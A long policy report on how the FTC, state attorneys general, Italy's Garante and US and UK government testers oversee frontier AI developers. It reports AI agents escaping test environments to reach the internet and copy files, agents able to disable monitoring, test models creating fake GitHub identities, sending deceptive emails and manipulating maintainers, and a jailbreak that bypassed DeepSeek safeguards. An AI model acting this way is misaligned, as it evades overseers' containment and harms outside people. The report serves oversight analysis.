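The FTC is not trying to slow development. According to ChannelNews' *La FTC ouvre une enquête sur OpenAI, Anthropic et les laboratoires d'IA*, an official told the New York Post that the United States must win the race to superintelligence and that the agency was not telling the companies to stop.

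### An "isolated" test that reaches the internet

Suppose a developer sells a coding assistant to businesses and states on its security page that it tests experimental agents "in an isolated environment with no internet access". During a test of their hacking skills, agents find a flaw in that environment, reach the internet and copy files from a company that stores software for thousands of programmers.

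In a deception case, the FTC would start with the security page and the test logs. "No internet access" is a factual claim, and the logs show that it was false. The developer might reply that the page described the environment as designed, and that nobody could have known about the flaw. That defence would weaken if staff had noticed agents reaching the internet weeks earlier, as an OpenAI team had before the Hugging Face breach, and the company had left the page unchanged. The company would then no longer have had a reasonable basis for the claim.

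Materiality would be harder to prove. Someone who pays for help with code may not care how the developer tests next year's model, but a bank that gives the assistant access to its systems might care a lot, because poor containment of experimental agents suggests that the developer's security may be weak in general. The FTC presumes that a company's express claims are material, but the company can rebut this with evidence that customers ignored them. If the sentence had appeared only in a technical paper for other researchers, the FTC might struggle to show that it influenced any purchase.

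The FTC could bring an unfairness case without relying on the security page. It would have to show that weak containment caused substantial injury or was likely to. It could probably show this if the agents copied private data belonging to many programmers. If they took a few public files and the storage company closed the hole in an afternoon, the agency would have to rely on the risk of something worse. The FTC would also have to show that the victims could not avoid the injury, which would be easy because neither the storage company nor its users had agreed to take part in the test.

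The developer would probably argue that tests of hacking skills benefit everyone by revealing dangerous abilities before a model reaches the public. The FTC could answer that the test would have had the same benefits with better barriers. It would need to identify a practical safeguard, such as a physically separate network or an alarm that stops the test when an agent makes an outside connection, and show that its cost was reasonable.

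Any order would have to be similarly specific. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because it required the company to maintain reasonable data security without specifying what that involved. An order to "contain agents adequately" could fail for the same reason. FTC staff would have to write technical rules for testing frontier models while developers are still learning what works.

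The companies and the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, describe such incidents differently. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack evidence that agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed", as quoted in Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Ferguson objects to treating agents as if they had wills of their own. He said on 25 September that audit trails had shown the systems carrying out instructions, according to CNA's *FTC chair suggests AI developers should be liable for conduct of agents*, a Reuters report. Section 5 does not require intent, so the FTC could win on either account. Criminal prosecutors would have more trouble. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee that the main American hacking statute applies to a person who intentionally gains access, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's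 agents are your problem*.

California's lawsuit is the closest real case, although it relies on state law. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the attorney general's office alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped while assuring the public that it ran experimental tests under strict controls and constant oversight. This is the same deception theory as in the example. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from its allegedly risky practices, as Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports.

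### The earlier record

The FTC first investigated OpenAI in July 2023. It sent the company a demand of about 20 pages concerning data security and ChatGPT's false statements about real people. The agency has not announced any charges as a result.

In January 2024 the FTC issued compulsory orders to OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft about the cloud companies' investments in the two AI developers (O'Brien, 2024, *FTC opens investigation into Big Tech's partnerships with leading AI startups*), which led to a staff report a year later. In September 2025 it opened a study of the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers, and sent orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI. The FTC conducted both studies under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it collect information from companies without suspecting them of wrongdoing. Arnold & Porter's *The FTC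 Ramps Up Its Pricing-Related Inquiries* (2026), which discusses a later study of prices, explains that recipients have 45 days to respond before the FTC can ask a court to compel them. A 6(b) study can supply evidence for a lawsuit, but it does not restrict any company by itself.

The FTC's completed cases mostly concern smaller companies that exaggerated what their AI could do. DoNotPay, for example, agreed to pay $193,000 after advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer.

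The agency went further with Rytr, a writing assistant that could generate customer reviews. In 2024 the FTC accused the company of giving users the means to post fake reviews, and Rytr accepted a consent order. Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented. He argued that the FTC had not proved substantial, unavoidable injury and should not punish the maker of a general tool because others might misuse it. After he became chairman, the FTC set the order aside in December 2025, saying that the complaint had not met the requirements of Section 5 and that the order burdened AI innovation.

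The Rytr decision narrows what the FTC is likely to attempt against a frontier developer whose customers misuse a model. It protects a developer less when the developer's own agents break into someone's computers during its tests, because no third party is involved in causing the harm. Ferguson can therefore pursue the October investigation without contradicting his dissent.

### The states' version of the same case

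State attorneys general enforce consumer-protection laws that resemble Section 5, and many can seek fines for a first offence. Nine states sued OpenAI under such laws between June and October 2026, and California did so later.

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June, seeking up to $10,000 per violation on ten counts, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General's Office also wants to hold Sam Altman, the chief executive, personally liable. Eight more states sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to Taylor, Friedman and Matelis's *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (2026), each state filed in its own courts and accused OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable people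 to serious risks.

The states have to prove much the same things as the FTC would in a deception case, but they have chosen easier facts. A promise that a chatbot is suitable for teenagers plainly affects whether parents let their children use it, so materiality is easier to prove than it is for a promise about laboratory tests. OpenAI's spokesman pointed to parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections, according to ANI's *Eight US states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT safety, seek stronger safeguards*.

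Some of the remedies would reach beyond ChatGPT. The eight states want courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can show that those models are aligned with human values, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. In September, Florida asked for an injunction to halt OpenAI's development of its technology while the state's case continues, ANI reports. If a judge granted either request, a consumer-protection statute would restrict training, which no federal agency has tried to do. A judge seems unlikely to grant either one. Courts generally fit the remedy to the violation, and a false claim about children's safety calls for correcting the claim and the product, so a judge would need further reasons to stop research on future models.

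Compulsory demands can also work slowly, as they have in California. The state's attorney general served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September. He complains that the company answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, according to The Vanguard USA. The FTC could meet the same resistance and would then have to go to court for documents before deciding whether to bring a case.

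### Late action, candour and politics

Critics of relying on the FTC point out that it usually acts after the damage is done. Its October demands came three months after the Hugging Face breach, and Ferguson has long opposed applying consumer law to advanced AI before anyone has demonstrated harm. The statute is broader than his policy. An unfair practice need only be likely to cause injury, deception requires no injury, and a consent order can impose safeguards for 20 years. A more interventionist chairman could act on a misleading safety claim before any agent escaped. Even then, the chairman would need a misleading claim or a likely injury to consumers, and could not demand proof of safety just because a company had started training a very capable model.

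Another concern is that the investigation punishes companies for being candid. The accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published of the summer's breaches are now potential evidence against them. According to the Associated Press, California's complaint already cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents inside the company could disable monitoring, and a research report in which OpenAI found that more capable models are harder to supervise. A cautious lawyer who read that complaint might advise a developer to publish less and to be wary of inviting in an evaluator like METR, whose files the government may later demand.

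Ferguson responds that companies also take a risk by staying silent. He suggested in September that the FTC's authority over companies that fail to disclose data breaches could extend to AI developers. A government task force that he co-chairs, the Super Intelligence Force, has since told AI companies to report incidents immediately. These measures give companies a reason to report a breach that has already injured someone, but they do little for voluntary research on dangers that have not yet hurt anyone, because a company can keep that research to itself. The FTC could reduce the problem by publicly promising lighter treatment to companies that report early and fix the fault.

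Deception law also gives companies a reason to make vaguer promises, since "we take containment seriously" is much harder to disprove than "no internet access". Zweifel-Keegan notes that the FTC could enforce commitments like the ones developers made at the White House in September. It could do so only if the commitments matter to consumers and are specific enough to break.

The FTC could also use this power to investigate a model's political answers. If a company advertises its chatbot as neutral or truthful, the FTC could call that claim deceptive, and an administration that disliked the chatbot's answers about an election could use the claim as a reason to investigate. The Trump administration has already connected Section 5 to model outputs. A December 2025 executive order told the FTC to explain when state laws requiring changes to a model's "truthful outputs" would conflict with the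 federal ban on deception.

The First Amendment limits how far this could go, because it protects political opinion and a court can refuse to enforce a demand that the agency issued in retaliation for speech. In August 2025 a federal judge blocked an FTC demand to Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, for that reason. Nothing reported about the October demands concerns political content. Still, an investigation takes money and management time well before a judge reviews it, and Anthropic told investors that it expected disproportionate government scrutiny to continue. The commission also has fewer internal critics than before, since President Trump dismissed its two Democratic members in March 2025. Minority members can influence later policy, as Ferguson did when he wrote the Rytr dissent that the agency later adopted.

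## Italy's data-protection authority and ChatGPT

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante), took ChatGPT off the Italian market for four weeks in spring 2023. The Garante enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which began to apply in 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT appeared. Europe's privacy regulators can themselves order a company to stop its conduct quickly, whereas the FTC has to persuade a judge.

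### How privacy law reaches a chatbot

The GDPR governs personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. Almost anything a company does with such data counts as processing, including collecting, storing and deleting it. The regulation applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. A company needs one of six legal bases before it processes personal data. The two that matter most for training an AI model are the person's consent and the company's "legitimate interest", which lets it use data without asking if that interest outweighs the effect on the people concerned. The company must also tell people what it does with their data, keep the data accurate and let people object to some uses.

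A general-purpose model can hardly avoid data-protection rules. OpenAI told the Garante that over 99% of the text in the first phase of training came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. It said it could not exclude personal information in advance because the model needed such information to learn how language works. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision in which it fined the company, records these answers.

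OpenAI has data-protection duties even towards people who have never used ChatGPT. For example, it has duties towards a teacher in Bologna if it trained the model on a newspaper article about her, if the chatbot wrongly tells a parent that she has a criminal record, or if her pupils type her name into the chatbot along with their complaints.

The Garante's leverage over ChatGPT comes mainly from its authority over users' data. ChatGPT cannot answer people in Italy without processing what they type, so an order to stop processing their data shuts down the service there. The Garante can issue such an order without showing that the model is dangerous, or even knowing what the model can do.

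### Four weeks without ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a software fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of paying subscribers, 440 of them in Italy. The Garante learned of the fault from the press and opened an investigation that soon covered much more than the fault. On 30 March the Garante's president signed an emergency order under Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, which allows an authority to restrict data processing temporarily or ban it. The full board ratified the order on 8 April.

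The order had four grounds. OpenAI had not properly informed people, including those who never used ChatGPT, that it collected their data. It appeared to have no legal basis for training on that data. The chatbot sometimes gave false information about people. Although OpenAI's terms set a minimum age of 13, it did not check users' ages.

The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it and gave the company 20 days to respond, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. OpenAI blocked Italian users almost at once but kept the model running everywhere else. Sam Altman wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, as The Decoder (2023) reported.

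The Garante and OpenAI met by video on 5 April. Six days later the Garante offered to suspend the order if OpenAI met seven conditions by 30 April, and it added two more with later deadlines. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) sets out all nine, and the table groups them with OpenAI's responses.

| What the Garante required | Deadline in 2023 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
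| Explain to users and non-users how it trains on their data, and show users the notice before they sign up | 30 April | Published a notice and linked it from the sign-up page |
| Let people object to the use of their data in training | 30 April | Added online forms, including one for non-users |
| Correct false statements about people, or delete the data if correction is technically impossible | 30 April | Took requests by form and email while it studied how to make corrections |
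| Stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training | 30 April | Chose legitimate interest |
| Ask users in Italy their age and keep minors out | 30 April | Refused under-13s; let those aged 13 to 17 in if they confirmed a parent's consent |
| Verify users' ages | Plan by 31 May, in use by 30 September | Hired Yoti, an age-checking company, for Italy only |
| Run an information campaign agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Placed newspaper notices and an interview without the Garante's agreement |

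OpenAI restored the service on 28 April (ANSA, *ChatGPT available in Italy again*, 2023). It applied many of the changes across Europe (Privacy Laws & Business, *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*), and the Garante noted that some also covered people outside Europe (ANSA).

OpenAI needed only 17 days from the offer to the reopening because none of the conditions required it to retrain the model. The hardest demand was correcting errors about people, because a language model has no record of the Bologna teacher that someone could edit. OpenAI later told the Garante that where it could not fix an error, it kept the person's information out of the chatbot's answers. The age checks were also imperfect, since one of Yoti's methods estimated a user's age from a selfie with an error of 1.79 years, enough to let some 12-year-olds through.

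### The €15 million fine

The investigation continued after the service returned. On 20 December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI, the first GDPR fine over generative AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). The Garante also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online.

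The Garante fined OpenAI €9 million for the missing legal basis, the poor notices and the lack of age checks, €320,000 for failing to notify it of the March breach, and €5.68 million for not running the 2023 information campaign properly. The total was about 1.58% of OpenAI's worldwide turnover in 2023, while the GDPR allows up to 4% for a serious violation by a company of that size. OpenAI said the fine was nearly twenty times its Italian revenue in the period, according to ThePrint. It could have settled for half the amount within 60 days, but it went to court.

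The Garante found that OpenAI could not prove it had chosen a legal basis for training before it began. It did not rule that developers may never train on text from the public web. The earliest document the company produced was a draft from 24 February 2023, almost three months after ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI argued that ChatGPT had started as a research preview, and that the GDPR became applicable only when Europeans took it up as a service. The Garante replied that a company must comply before it processes personal data. This is a sound reading of the law, but a developer can comply by writing its assessment earlier and still train on the same text.

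### How an Irish subsidiary defeated the fine

When a company processes data across several EU countries, the GDPR makes the authority in the country of its main European base the lead regulator. This rule, called the one-stop-shop, spares the company from answering separately to every national authority. Other authorities can contribute to the lead authority's decision but normally can't make their own. OpenAI had no base in the EU when it launched ChatGPT, so it didn't have this protection.

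OpenAI founded its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the Italian order. The Irish Data Protection Commission recognised it as OpenAI's European establishment on 15 February 2024. By then the Garante had opened its penalty proceedings, but it did not adopt the fine until November. The Garante kept jurisdiction over the violations it considered finished and referred the ones it considered continuing to the Irish commission, including one concerning the accuracy of the chatbot's statements about people.

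On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's civil court, annulled the whole decision. A year earlier it had suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. The judge, Damiana Colla, relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the lead authority if the company acquires a main base in Europe before the final decision. The Garante argued that this applied only to continuing violations. Colla found no legal basis for that distinction, which would also have forced courts to decide what kind of violation had occurred before deciding which authority could judge it.

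The judge did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law. The law firm ADVANT Nctm nonetheless considers the ruling, in practical terms, a defeat for the Garante on the merits (*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order*, 2026). That is true of the fine, though another authority could still reach the same findings as the Garante. The Garante says it has removed the decision from its website only temporarily. In March it was waiting for the court's reasons before deciding whether to appeal, and it is unclear whether it did.

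*Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique of the judgment, argues that the case may now fall under no authority's jurisdiction. A country's authority takes the lead when a company has its base in that country, and OpenAI had no Irish base when it launched ChatGPT. Ireland may therefore lack power over violations that ended before the base existed, while the ruling bars every other country from punishing them. No court has tested the judgment's assumption that Ireland can take over. OpenAI doesn't appear to have set up its Irish subsidiary to escape a penalty, since it did so before the Italian order. A later developer could move deliberately for that purpose, and PPC Land points out that the one-stop-shop gives companies an incentive to settle in a single jurisdiction.

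The GDPR still lets any national authority, including Italy's Garante, take urgent provisional measures on its own territory for up to three months. The Garante could therefore probably block ChatGPT again in an emergency, but the Irish authority would take the lead on any lasting measures.

### The order against DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had no European base when its chatbot became popular in January 2025. The app gained millions of downloads within days, and at the end of the month the Garante ordered the two companies behind it to stop processing Italian users' data, according to the authority's *Relazione sull'attività 2025* (2026). The companies had told the Garante that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them.

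That reply explains much of the difference from 2023, when OpenAI negotiated and was back within a month. The DeepSeek order was still in force in March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). About a dozen European authorities have also opened investigations, which they can do because no lead authority is in charge of the case. If DeepSeek opened a European office, the reasoning of the Rome judgment could end those investigations before any produced a fine.

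The order applies only to DeepSeek's own service. The company publishes its models' weights, so an Italian firm can download a DeepSeek model and run it on its own computers without sending any data to China. The Garante could then investigate only how that firm handles personal data.

### Ireland, Meta and X

Many American technology companies have their European base in Ireland, so the Irish authority now has more influence over developers than the Garante does. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause its plan to train language models on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe. Meta resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices, easier ways to object, measures to remove identifying details and filters on what the models could reveal. The Cross-Border Data Forum's account treats this as proof that a regulator can change a company's practices without a fine. The pause delayed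 Meta's use of the posts by almost a year, but Meta kept training on other data and released several new models in that time, including Llama 4.

In August 2024 the Irish authority went to the High Court in Dublin to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot made by X's sister company xAI. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended the following month. Here too the restriction applied to a set of data, and xAI could still train Grok without those posts.

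Formal penalties have been rare. By March 2026 no other European authority had issued a final decision on the launch of ChatGPT, although Spain, Poland, France and several German states had opened investigations. Multiplayer.it's *Il Garante della Privacy multa Character.AI per violazioni nella protezione dei dati* reports that the Garante has since fined Character Technologies, which makes the companion chatbot Character.AI, €158,000 over its handling of data and the protection of minors.

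### The limits of a privacy order

Privacy regulators have changed what developers tell people, who can use their products and which personal data they train on. They have also affected launch dates. In June 2023, after the Irish data-protection authority asked for more information, Google postponed the European launch of Bard, its first chatbot, by about a month.

The GDPR could in theory apply to a model itself. France's authority requires anyone who trains a model on personal data to analyse whether someone could extract those data from it, according to DLA Piper (2026). If someone could, the GDPR may cover the finished model as well as its training text. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board accepted that an authority might order a developer to delete a model it had trained unlawfully. Such an order would cost a frontier developer far more than €15 million. It would also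 be hard to enforce against a company that keeps its weights in the United States, and the regulator would have to argue that a fault in the training data justifies destroying a product that millions of people use.

The GDPR gives the Garante little basis for restricting what a model can do. It requires companies to assess high-risk processing in advance, but only for risks that arise from processing people's data. An ambitious regulator might try to bring dangerous model behaviour into that assessment. A developer with clear notices, a documented legal basis and working age checks could still release a model that is very good at breaking into hospital computers, and the Garante would have little ground to object until someone used it to reach patients' records. None of the nine conditions of 2023 required OpenAI to test what its model could do, and the EU has since dealt with the risk from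 dangerous capabilities in the AI Act.

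## Voluntary government testing in the United States and Britain

Government testers in the United States and Britain examine what frontier models can do, including whether they can break into a hospital's computers, a danger that privacy law hardly addresses. They depend on developers to provide the models. The American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which signs an agreement with each company. The British tester is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In June 2026 President Trump ordered a separate review, in which the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks.

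### CAISI's agreements with developers

The Biden administration founded CAISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. When the Trump administration renamed the institute in June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security". CAISI's main work stayed much the same, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Staff still test whether a model could help someone attack computer systems or make biological or chemical weapons.

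Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first testing agreements in 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed on 5 May 2026, and a spokesperson said the two older partnerships continued under updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Meta was not among the five. No law requires a company to sign or stops it from leaving. CAISI also has no permanent basis in law, so an administration could close it or change its work without asking Congress. Some lawmakers had drafted bills to change that, but none had passed by May.

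The agreements let government staff test a model before and after its release. Developers often supply a version with reduced or removed safeguards (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). With full safeguards, the model might refuse to write an attack program, and testers would not learn whether it could write one for a criminal who stole the weights or got around the safeguards. Some testing can take place in classified environments, and specialists from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

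Agents are harder to test than chatbots. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is joining the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that there is no standard process yet for testing how safely agents act, even on a task as simple as booking a flight. A tester who checks only the final booking would miss that the agent had sent the traveller's passport number to the wrong website. To catch such errors, the tester has to read every step the agent took, and there may be thousands.

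The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about tests, according to the Congressional Research Service. CAISI still published some results. In late 2024 it and its British counterpart released joint reports on pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which it could test without the company's consent because anyone can download the weights. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

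CAISI stopped publishing such reports in 2026, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Officials and the company that submits a model can still learn what the testers found. The company's customers, competitors and independent researchers can't, so they can't tell whether a test was thorough.

### A small office without a permanent director

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press. Testers need computing time, specialists who could earn far more at the companies they examine, and realistic copies of the systems that a model might attack. Ten million dollars does not buy much of this, and five of the largest developers may each submit several models a year.

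The centre also lost two directors in 2026. In April the Commerce Department hired Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, who held the job for four days. He had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take it. White House officials had worried about his connection to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration, according to a Washington Post report cited by Tom's Hardware. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has also served as CAISI's acting director.

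In November two former government officials who knew of the discussions told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. The account rests on these two sources, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre and pointed instead to its new Super Intelligence Force.

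Critics of the new arrangement fear that political appointees will soften or suppress findings that would embarrass an AI company. Its defenders think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could be right, since the centre could have the money to run more tests but less freedom to report the results. The halt in publication makes the critics' concern more serious, because outsiders can't notice a softened finding without something to compare it with.

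OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. Its policy paper of 2 June proposed that civilian scientists at CAISI oversee the safety of frontier models, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. The same day, the White House gave the leading role to the NSA. Sam Altman still said the president's order "gets the balance right".

### Executive Order 14409

The order followed an alarm about cyber attacks. In April Anthropic had warned that its Mythos model was adept at finding weaknesses in software, and had strictly limited its release. In early May the press reported that the administration was considering a compulsory review of new models. Trump chose a voluntary one. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of Executive Order 14409, sets out the process in section 3:

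1. Officials develop a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities and choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing qualifies. The NSA's director decides, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA.
3. The developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
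4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that they can use the model to find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

The benchmark is secret, but a simple version might consist of 50 simulated company networks. A model would be a covered frontier model if it took control of at least ten of them without human help.

The order counts the 30 days back from the date when a developer gives a covered model to trusted partners, although news reports often count them back from public release. If a developer plans to give the model to banks and power companies on 1 October, the government can have it from 1 September. The developer chooses the later date of public release, and the order sets no minimum period for the partners' access before then. The government could therefore keep testing while the partners use the model, if the developer allows it.

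Under Section 3(c) of the order, nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. If NSA testers found a model alarming, they could tell the developer and ask it to delay the release, but the order would not let them forbid it. This disclaimer covers only the review. Section 5 preserves all powers that agencies have under other laws, and the Commerce Department relied on one of these when it used export controls against Anthropic later in June.

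The order also requires confidentiality, protection of intellectual property and safeguards against insiders who might leak a model. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order provides no new money. The order gives NIST only a consulting role. CAISI's agreements continue separately, so a developer may face two sets of government testers with different questions.

### A framework that the White House will not publish

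The order gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary framework with developers. They finished on time, a White House official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August the White House held a staff-level meeting on the framework with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies. The White House does not plan to publish the text, and only companies in the process will receive the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

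Accounts differ on which companies have joined. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. The White House announced no agreements afterwards, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), but companies could have accepted the terms without signing anything. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia as participants. The NSA's deputy director would not name any participants when he spoke later that month, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

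Most of what is known about the framework comes from unnamed people who attended or heard about the briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers only closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework apparently does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". Officials from several agencies review the models, and they encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release, not early versions. During the 30 days, the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, logs everyone who uses it and limits its own employees' access.

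The reported definition differs from the order in two ways. It refers to "national security risks", which could include help with biological weapons, whereas the order's benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. It also exempts models with public weights, which the order does not. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether officials widened the test, narrowed it or summarised it loosely at a meeting.

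### Models the US government has reviewed

Companies were giving the government early access to their models before the framework existed. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework was likely to resemble the evaluations already under way. The table lists the models, apart from Anthropic's, whose developers have confirmed early access since June.

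| Model | Date in 2026 | What the developer disclosed | Effect on the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | 9 July (debut) | Officials tested it and discussed it with OpenAI | OpenAI made many changes but did not describe them |
| Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber | 21 July (announcement) | The government had it before release | None reported |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 3 September (release began) | OpenAI submitted it for voluntary review | Officials asked for no changes, according to OpenAI |
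| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September (announcement) | The government was receiving early access | Google tied wider release to the end of testing |

GPT-5.6 is the best evidence that a voluntary review can change a product. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) reports that Altman welcomed the testing "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick". He did not say what the company had changed, so the changes might have been to the model's safeguards or merely to the list of early customers. The talks also took place soon after the export restrictions on Anthropic, so OpenAI had reason to accommodate officials who had just restricted a competitor.

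GPT-6 Astra came next and is the first model known to have gone through review after officials completed the framework. OpenAI had placed Astra at its own "critical" level for cyber capabilities, which covers models that can find previously unknown flaws in well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. Asked about the review in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman pointed out that it was voluntary and added, "But we of course did it."

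OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the government had not identified anything the company needed to change. The Next Web (2026) calls that "a weaker statement than it sounds", because officials had no authority to require changes. The remark could mean that OpenAI's safeguards satisfied expert testers, but it could equally mean that 30 days were too short, or that the testers looked only at what the model could do and left the safeguards to the company. The government has published nothing that shows which explanation is right.

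Google gave the testers more influence over the timing of Gemini 4 Argon's release. It first released the model only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts and said it would gather feedback before releasing it widely, according to Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Wider release would wait until US agencies and a small group of partners had finished testing, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google’s most ambitious AI model yet*. Google set this condition voluntarily and could drop it.

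### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) in November 2023, at about the same time as the American one, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has no licensing power and cannot compel a developer to hand over a model. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, describes its role as more institutionalised than the one the American order creates, although testing is voluntary in both countries. UK AISI tests models before release and has kept publishing results since its American counterpart stopped.

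In July 2026 the institute ran cybersecurity evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5. Its staff deliberately gave the models internet access and switched off key classifiers, the separate programs that monitor a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous requests.

Nolan reports that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. They created false identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. They also tried to manipulate maintainers, the people who look after a shared piece of software. An attacker who fools a maintainer may be able to slip harmful code into a program that thousands of companies install. GitHub confirmed that the activity broke its terms of service.

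The institute says the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours, not 19 separate incidents. The totals can't be converted into failure rates without the number of test runs, so they don't show that Mythos 5 is eight times as dangerous as GPT-5.6 Sol. The results also don't describe the products customers use, which have their classifiers switched on. The tests do show that two leading models selected targets outside the test environment they were given. The institute's researchers say they don't fully understand why.

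The evaluation is not known to have changed either model's release. OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Anthropic was already sharing Mythos 5 with selected customers. The clearest effect was on UK AISI itself, which began building network controls and real-time monitoring for its own tests. Like the developers, the institute had mistakenly let agents reach real targets during tests of hacking skills. Unlike the Australian government in the Medicare case, it could examine the records itself, and it published an account that embarrassed both the institute and the companies.

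### Objections to the American review

Under the order, the NSA's director helps set the threshold and decides which models cross it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that this leaves no qualified outsider to catch a mistake. She proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres have the necessary security clearances and do not depend on developers' money. Government officials would still make the final decision.

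Her proposal would add time and some cost, and it would increase independence from companies more than from the government, since these centres depend on contracts with the agencies they would be checking. It would at least expose errors in the benchmark to a second group of specialists. Extra assessors would not, however, remove another conflict of interest. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum directing security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff. The NSA exploits software flaws to collect intelligence, so the agency that judges whether a model is dangerously good at hacking may also want to use it.

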